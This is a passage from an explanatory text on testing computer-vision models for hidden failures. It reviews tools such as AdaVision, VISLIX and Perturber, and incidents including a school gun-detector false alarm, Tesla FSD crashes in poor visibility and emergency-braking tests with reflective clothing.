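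These percentages overstate the saving in effort. Workers saw the model's output before they submitted a page, so they could discard any number of failed attempts, and the 27 per cent is based only on submitted pages. The stronger result is that the workers found a different kind of error. Attenberg and colleagues trained one new model on the errors the workers found and another on the errors from the usual check. Each did well on errors from its own source and poorly on those from the other.

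They take the first model's success as a sign that the workers had found whole areas the original model got wrong, rather than isolated errors. That is plausible, but the payment rule may have contributed to this result. The bonus doesn't shrink for near-copies, so a worker who finds one page that earns 50 cents has good reason to look for more like it. Bansal and Weld later made the same objection to the bandit's reward.

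Anyone who adapts the scheme to object detectors has to decide how much to pay workers for finding a missed object. A missed object has no confidence score, so if the bonus depended on confidence, workers would earn nothing for finding one and would look only for wrong labels. One remedy would be a fixed bonus for each object that the detector misses completely.

### From single errors to patterns

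In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020), people define patterns of errors, which are then used to find other possible errors. For the earlier classifier that had seen only black dogs, a worker might write "white dogs" instead of submitting one photograph of a white dog. One photograph doesn't show what caused the error. A pattern is more useful to a developer because anyone can test it on new photographs, which may show that it is wrong.

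In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) give workers a rule the model uses and ask them to create examples that fit the rule but that the model gets wrong. Given the rule "white or brown means cat", a worker would look for a white dog. The rules help workers focus their search, but can't lead them to errors that no stated rule covers.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes CATS4ML, a public challenge to find image classifiers' unknown unknowns in the Open Images collection.

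### How AdaVision picks the next photographs

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) presented AdaVision, which combines patterns with a search that adapts to each result. They tested it on classifiers, captioning models and an object detector. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, turns the topic into a list of numbers, and AdaVision fetches the photographs with the most similar numbers from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images. AdaVision then runs the detector on these photographs, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.

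For the next round, the tool draws up to three of the photographs the user has marked, strongly favouring failures. A failure has a weight of one plus the model's confidence, and a pass has a weight of one minus it. If a user has marked a failure with a confidence of 0.9, a pass with 0.9 and a pass with 0.5, the weights are 1.9, 0.1 and 0.5, so each draw picks the failure 76 per cent of the time. If the model gives no confidence, the tool sets it to 1, so a pass has a weight of zero and is never drawn. That rule presumably covers a stop sign for which the detector returned nothing.

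The tool mixes the chosen photographs, in random proportions, into one list of numbers $q_i$. It then blends this list with the topic's own list $q_t$:

$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_i + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_t$$

$\theta$ is the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the tool searches for photographs like the past failures, and at $\lambda = 1$ it searches for the topic alone. With an angle of 60 degrees and $\lambda = 0.25$, the failures get a weight of 0.82 and the topic 0.30. This puts the new query a quarter of the way along the arc from the failures to the topic. If a few of the failures show snow, the next photographs will tend to show stop signs in snow, even though the user never typed "snow".

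The tool skips near-copies of photographs it has already shown. It also trains two small classifiers on the user's marks in less than a second. One predicts whether a new result is a pass or a failure, and the other predicts whether the photograph is on topic. The tool puts likely failures at the top of the list, so the user can confirm them and skip the rest.

The tool uses the language model GPT-3 to generate new topics. For example, it prompts GPT-3 for conditions that make a stop sign hard to see or for things of the same shape. It then repeats the prompt, adding the user's most failure-prone topics as examples.

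### What counts as a bug

Gao and colleagues call a topic *t* a bug if the model fails on it far more often than on images in general:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(X\mid t)}[\text{test}(x)\text{ fails}] \gg \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(X)}[\text{test}(x)\text{ fails}]$$

The left side is the failure rate on images that fit the topic, and the right side is the failure rate on all images. This is close to the definition of a failure group given earlier, except that "far more often" has no fixed margin.

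In their user study, Gao and colleagues counted a topic as a bug once a participant had found eight failures in it, or ten for classifiers and captions, regardless of how many photographs the model handled correctly. The tool picks photographs because they resemble failures, so these counts can't be used as the failure rate in the definition, for the reasons given in the section on small samples.

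### The study with 40 participants

All 40 participants had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Sixteen of them tested the object detector in Google's Cloud Vision service on bicycles and stop signs, categories on which it had an average precision of 0.7 to 0.8. A photograph counted as a failure only if it showed a bicycle or stop sign and the detector found none of them. Participants therefore looked only for complete misses and wrong labels, and ignored cases where the detector found one bicycle but missed another.

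Each participant did one round with the full tool and one with a reduced version, in random order and with a different category each time. The reduced version still fetched photographs for any topic the user typed and ran the model on them, so it was a much stronger baseline than the Hugging Face page in the fAIlureNotes trial.

| Task | Participants | Minutes per round | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
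| Image classification | 16 | 20 | 0.59 |
| Object detection | 16 | 15 | 0.88 |
| Image captioning | 8 | 20 | 0.97 |

Participants found close to twice as many failures with the full tool. Judging by the published test statistics, the effect size of 0.88 appears to be the average gain per person divided by the spread of those gains. If the gains followed a bell curve, this would mean that about four in five people found more failures with the full tool.

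Across all three tasks, 28 of the 40 participants found at least one bug with the full tool, and 16 did with the reduced one. Twelve found two or more with the full tool, and only one did with the reduced one. The number of bugs matters more than the number of failures, because ten failures on photographs of snow-covered signs amount to one discovery. Participants also rated the search as less difficult with the full tool, giving it 3.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.10 for the reduced one.

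The reduced version lacked GPT-3's topics, the automatic pass-or-fail labels and the adaptive retrieval, so the study can't show which of the three helped. Gao and colleagues tested the retrieval separately on 12 broad topics, six of them for detection, such as "a photo of a cyclist on the road". One of the researchers labelled the first 100 photographs that each method fetched. Once the adaptive method had found a few failures, it did better than a search on the topic alone. Because a researcher did all the labelling, the experiment shows that the method works for a patient expert, but not how much of the participants' gain came from it.

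The only evidence that AdaVision's suggested topics help is the participants' opinion. Of the 34 who used the suggestions, 24 found them helpful. In the fAIlureNotes trial, only one person used a suggested prompt, and only once. The tasks may explain the difference. AdaVision's users were told to find as many failure-prone topics as they could and to move on after eight or ten failures, so they kept needing new ideas. Marking a photograph as a pass or a failure is also much quicker than drawing boxes on it, so they could get through their own ideas sooner.

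Participants found that Cloud Vision misses stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, which a driver would probably have expected. Some of the classifier's errors were stranger. It associated witches' hats with cauldrons and kitchen worktops with microwaves, and named these objects in photographs that didn't contain them. The participants made no predictions beforehand, so no one can count how many of the bugs were unexpected.

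### Do the failures recur on fresh photographs?

A topic is useful to a developer only if the model also fails on new photographs that fit it. Gao and colleagues tested this in a comparison with Domino, a program that finds groups of failures automatically. Domino takes a labelled test collection and sorts the images of one category into clusters that CLIP represents similarly and on which the model makes similar errors. It then captions each cluster. One version fills in templates such as "a photo of [blank] banana" and keeps the result that fits the cluster best, and another uses a captioning model.

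The comparison covered two image classifiers and six categories, including bananas and brooms, with five topics per category from each method. For each topic, the researchers used its name to retrieve photographs from LAION-5B and labelled the first 50 that fitted the topic, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen.

| Source of topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
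|---|---|---|
| Plain category name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, template captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The stronger classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on AdaVision's topics about 20 times as often as on ordinary pictures of the same objects. It still got more than 70 per cent of the photographs in these topics right, so errors are common in a topic such as "banana on a kitchen worktop" but don't always occur. Users had found the topics while testing only ViT-H/14, but the topics were even harder for ResNet-50, which suggests that many of them are difficult for classifiers in general.

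ViT-H/14 also failed on these topics outside the collection in which people had found them, with a failure rate of 23.3 per cent on photographs from a Google image search.

Domino's task was harder than AdaVision's. It searched the ImageNet test set, which has only 50 photographs per category. ViT-H/14 classifies about 90 per cent of the bananas and brooms correctly, so Domino had roughly five errors per category to sort into five clusters. AdaVision's users could search five billion images. Because the collections differed so much in size, the table can't show how much the human users contributed to AdaVision's results.

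The person's contribution is clearer in how the failures are described. Of Domino's template captions, 62 per cent were nonsense or didn't mention the category, as in "a photo of skiing at sandal", compared with 33 per cent of the captioning model's. The table leaves out such captions. Others made sense but missed the cause of the failures. One described a woman on a chair holding a broom, yet ViT-H/14 failed on only 10 per cent of new photographs that fitted the description. AdaVision's users could see from the next batch of images that such a guess was wrong and change it.

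Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 photographs from AdaVision's topics. Accuracy on other photographs from those topics rose from 72.6 to 91.2 per cent. The same amount of training on ordinary pictures of the objects raised it to 82.5 per cent. Overall accuracy on ImageNet didn't change. Training a detector this way would take more work, because users mark only a pass or a failure, so someone would have to draw the correct boxes first.

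All these rates are for classifiers. The study did not measure how often Cloud Vision misses a snow-covered stop sign in new photographs. The search may work less well for images more specialised than street scenes, such as medical scans, because CLIP and LAION-5B are weaker there. CLIP also handles long topics poorly, especially ones that depend on who is doing what to whom.

### Error groups for detectors

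Programs like Domino describe each photograph as a whole, which suits classifiers. But a detector may draw ten correct boxes and one wrong one on a street photograph, and a description of the whole picture can't separate them. *VISLIX* therefore describes each error with two crops, one of the box and one of an area twice its size. In one case, a detector labelled three barrels "car". The larger crop shows that the barrels are in the sidecar of a motorcycle, which probably caused the error.

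The program looks for dense clusters among these descriptions and leaves out isolated errors. A vision-language model then answers questions about each error, including up to ten rounds of follow-up questions from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 condenses the answers into an explanation of the cluster.

Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance, none of whom had helped build the tool, each tried it for half an hour. The detectors were versions of Fast R-CNN, an older design, each trained to find one kind of object in PASCAL VOC photographs. For cars, the tool had found 13 groups. One came from airports, where the detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars, and another consisted largely of motorcycles.

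On a map of the person detector's errors, one of the experts noticed a dense patch that the program hadn't marked as a group. It contained people with horses, and the detector often labelled parts of the horse "person". The same expert found that some of the car detector's "errors" were real cars that the people who labelled the photographs had left out.

Another expert suspected that snow was causing errors and typed a query for cars in snowy weather. The resulting group had 5 false detections and 8 missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies 3 correct detections. Precision and recall are bound to be low in such a group because the query searches only the explanations of errors, and a correctly detected car is included only if it lies close to one of those errors. To test the suspicion fairly, the expert would need every snowy photograph in the collection, including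 those in which the detector made no mistakes.

The experts liked the tool, though two of them found its explanations superficial. Some explanations were wrong. For one group, GPT-3.5 attributed the dog detector's errors to mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the more likely problem was that these objects hid part of the dog. For another, its explanation was that the chair detector had confused chairs with fabric and wigs, when the problem was that the chairs were tiny. An expert who trusts such an explanation could spend a day collecting the wrong images. Testing the explanation on a few new images first would take less time.

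The study had no comparison tool, so it can't show that the experts found more with VISLIX than they would have by scrolling through the errors. There is indirect evidence that the groups were worth finding. When the researchers gave the person detector one more round of training with extra images resembling eight groups the experts had chosen, its mAP rose from 75.4 to between 78.5 and 78.8. The same extra round on the original images lowered it to 72.7. The researchers appear to have measured mAP on the photographs the groups came from, which would favour the method somewhat.

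### Changing a scene by hand

AdaVision and VISLIX show people existing photographs, whereas Perturber lets them change one property of an image at a time. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes this web tool, which shows a three-dimensional dog or vehicle with sliders for more than 20 properties, including camera angle, lighting, background and texture. As the user moves a slider, the tool shows side by side how two image classifiers respond.

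Five machine-learning researchers tried it, including three of the paper's co-authors. Four of the five had sessions of about an hour. One described the aim as "How can I break a model?" The researchers preferred to rotate, zoom or move the object, replace the background, or do both at once.

The most interesting guesses were about a model that had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on images containing patterns optimised to cause errors. Two participants noticed that this model was unusually sensitive to the background, and three noticed that rotating or zooming the image led to mistakes, even though adversarial training should make a model more robust.

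Sietzen and colleagues then checked both guesses on a different classifier, ResNet-50. The adversarially trained version correctly classified 12.3 per cent of real photographs with misleading backgrounds, compared with 22.3 per cent for the ordinary version and 11.1 per cent for random guessing. To test rotation, they turned four three-dimensional models through 140 degrees. For three of the four, the scores of the leading labels changed more in the adversarially trained version.

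Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures too, which may explain part of the gap on backgrounds. Even so, the two steps are a good model for testers. Playing with one scene produced a guess in minutes, and a separate measurement on other images and another network tested it. The second step matters because someone using a live tool can easily find a meaningless result at one slider position. One participant expected a model trained on painted textures to be especially sensitive to blur, but it wasn't in the scene he tried.

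The tool works with classifiers, but the idea also applies to detectors, and a designer can approximate it with a phone. Eva could film a toy car on a table while running the detector on the video, and turn the car slowly until its bounding box disappears. She would then photograph several other cars at that angle before drawing any conclusion about the angle.

### How practitioners search for failures

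People may not use such tools at work, even if the tools do well in studies. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 data scientists and engineers, each with at least three years in industry or public organisations. They gave each one a made-up computer-vision model and asked whether to release it or fix its failures first.

The interviewees took different steps and differed in when they judged a model ready, and they often needed help from colleagues in other roles. They found and corrected some failures but overlooked others. Most didn't know the research on finding and fixing them, even where it would have helped.

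Balayn and colleagues call for more guidance, broader training and tools that cover neglected problems, such as faults in a dataset's content and models that break under small changes. They don't recommend a standard procedure, because the right checks depend on the use. The engineers' answers suggest that tools need to be available through the software people already use. A made-up case is an imperfect guide to daily work, though, and someone with a real release date might search more or less thoroughly.

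## Failures of detectors in use

Accidents and false alarms don't depend on a tester's choice of images, so they can expose failures that nobody thought to look for. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a Maryland school mistook a snack packet for a gun. Teslas have crashed in scenes made hard by glare, fog and dust. In track tests of production cars, two failed to slow for a pedestrian dummy wearing reflective strips, an unexpected variation in clothing. In all three cases, we can only infer whether earlier testing would have revealed the failure.

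### A snack packet and a gun alarm

Omnilert, the system that Kenwood High School in Baltimore County used to spot guns in camera images, flagged a 16-year-old student one evening as possibly holding one. He had eaten a bag of Doritos outside the school after football practice and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, he told The Banner, a local news outlet, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the bag.

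The police responded to the detector's false alert even though safety staff had already cancelled it. Particle News, a site that summarises other outlets' reports, gives a timeline based on school district records. The alert came at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff cancelled it by 7:06. The principal still reported it at 7:17, and the police arrived at about 7:23. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* (2025) likewise attributes the handcuffing to miscommunication among administrators after the alert.

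According to Particle News, the district and an Omnilert spokesperson said that the system had operated as designed and attributed the mistake to poor lighting. Both statements can be true if the system is designed to flag anything that might be a gun and let a person decide, but a gun label on a snack packet is still a false detection. The company declined to release the image, so outsiders can't judge how much the packet looked like a gun. The quick cancellation suggests that people could tell the difference, though the staff may have had more information than the detector.

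County councilman Julian Jones called for a review of the school's procedures and told The Banner that serious incidents have "multiple failure points". The district has since introduced annual retraining for staff and clearer rules on whom to alert after hours. These measures may prevent another armed response, but they don't make the detector less likely to flag a snack packet.

Tests with related categories could plausibly have revealed this confusion. A list of things students hold would soon include phones, drinks bottles and snack packets, whereas a dictionary would relate guns only to other weapons. Even then, a handful of pictures might not have been enough. If the detector mistakes a packet for a gun in one picture out of 1,000, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test on 100 independent pictures of packets. In use, a camera that takes one picture a second would record 1,000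 pictures in 17 minutes, and a school has many cameras. If the company is right about the lighting, pictures of packets in dim light would have been a better test than the same number in daylight.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It detects the road ahead using only cameras. On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of poor visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of what reduced visibility.

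On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an "engineering analysis", which could be the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics. The agency's 2026 document of the same title lists more crashes and describes the suspected defect more narrowly.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
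| Suspected defect | Controls don't react properly to poor visibility | Software doesn't notice that the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver |

The software in the last row dates from mid-2021, when Tesla began to stop using radar and introduced a system to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

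Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know which cars had received it.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA put 24 sets of questions to Tesla. It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test the software meant to detect poor visibility. It also asked about "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the agency considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets this as a challenge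 to Tesla's decision to remove radar.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears to have neither requested a recall nor closed the investigation.

Hard-scene tests would very probably have shown that the cameras lose vehicles in glare or fog, though this is an inference. The 2019 benchmark for detectors already included artificial fog, and low sun was an obvious condition to test because drivers are familiar with it. Tesla must have anticipated the general problem, because it built software to deal with it.

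Tests on single photographs would have been much less likely to reveal the late warnings. To measure them, a tester has to run the detector and the warning software together on video in which visibility gets worse. The dangerous moments are when the detector misses a vehicle and the software gives no warning. The tester also has to record when each warning appears, because a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres in a second. If the test recorded only whether a warning appeared, one given a second before impact would count as a success.

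Making the software more sensitive can create danger, because drivers may ignore frequent warnings and a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash. The July letter includes a question about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and about any resulting increase in missed detections. Testers would have to try both clear and foggy scenes to notice such a trade-off.

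### Reflective strips on a test track

Reflective strips make pedestrians easier for drivers to see at night. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, published tests of whether the strips also help automatic emergency braking systems detect pedestrians. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that researchers drove each of three production cars from the 2023 model year at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing its path. They tested the cars with no lighting at the crossing, with 10 lux and with the federally recommended 20 lux.

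The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints (Carrier Management, 2025). The collision figures below cover all outfits and light levels. The ratings come from the institute's earlier night-time tests.

| Car | Runs in which it hit the dummy | Earlier night-time rating |
|---|---|---|
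| Honda CR-V | 84% | Advanced |
| Mazda CX-5 | 88% | Not evaluated |
| Subaru Forester | One run | Superior |

The CR-V and the CX-5 didn't slow at all for the dummy with reflective strips, but the strips can't account for most of the collisions. If each outfit had an equal number of runs, the dummy wore strips in a quarter of them. Even if the CR-V hit the dummy in all of those runs, it must also have hit it in 79 per cent of the others, and the CX-5 in 84 per cent. Both cars therefore did badly at night in general, and worse when the dummy wore strips.

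The Forester's results show that a production car could handle these conditions, but not what went wrong in the other two cars. One guess is that the bright strips broke up the wearer's outline, and another is that the training images included few people dressed like this.

The standard IIHS test would not have revealed the problem with reflective strips, because its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The usual image variations probably wouldn't have revealed it either. Reflective strips send the headlights' beam back towards the car, so a few narrow patches become very bright while the rest of the person stays dark. Darkening a photograph dims the whole picture, and blurring or rotating it doesn't change anyone's clothes. A tester could paint strips onto a night-time photograph, but it would be more reliable to photograph a colleague in dark clothes, with and without strips, from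 the driver's seat with the headlights on.

Most testers would not have expected strips that make a person easier for drivers to see to cause a detection failure. A tester who wanted to make pedestrians harder to detect would naturally dress them in black, and one working from a general list of hard conditions, such as the one behind fAIlureNotes' Challenge rule, would try darkness and crowds. If the detector returned no box, there was also no low confidence score to alert testers to the failure. The IIHS researchers found it because they tested conspicuous clothing directly and varied it separately from the lighting.

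### What incident records leave out

Incident reports rarely include a count of the times when nothing went wrong. Dividing nine Tesla crashes by 3.2 million vehicles gives a tiny number with little meaning, because it doesn't account for how often each driver uses FSD or drives in fog. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, starting in July 2024, after the fatal crash. It didn't ask for a breakdown by weather, so it could calculate crashes per mile with FSD overall but not in fog.

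Even with exact mileage, the crash rate would have a wide margin of error. If crashes occur independently, a count of nine gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 17 for the expected number. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told it that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD in a uniform way. Investigators had also looked harder and more time had passed by the second count, so the rise from four crashes to nine doesn't show that the system got worse.

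Crash rates may show a benefit that a list of failures does not. Earlier IIHS research found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent, as AutoInformed reports. That average could include a car that never slows for pedestrians wearing reflective strips, just as a detector can have a good mAP while missing every fallen bicycle.

Some errors are much more likely than others to be reported as incidents. The false alarm at Kenwood High School became news because armed police responded to it. If the principal had known that the alert was cancelled, few people outside the school would have heard of it. If the system misses a real gun and nobody fires it, there may be no record. News reports on gun detectors are therefore weak evidence of whether false alarms or misses are more common.

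The detector is only one part of each system. A car that doesn't slow for a dummy may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. The Tesla investigation offers more direct evidence of missed vehicles, but those crashes also involved drivers who didn't intervene in time. NHTSA suspects they may not have known FSD's view was impaired. It has asked why a 2024 update changed the colour of one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A better detector or a louder warning might have prevented some of these crashes.

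Outsiders can seldom find out which part failed. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential and publish only a redacted version of their answers. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that no public version of Tesla's response was available in a separate inquiry into its robotaxis. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with redacted federal crash records.

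An incident can still provide a good first image for adaptive testing. A tester with access to the school's detector could photograph snack packets in the same evening light, then change the light, the packet and how the student holds it, one at a time. That would show whether the alarm was a rare accident or part of a failure group, which can't be determined from the incident alone.
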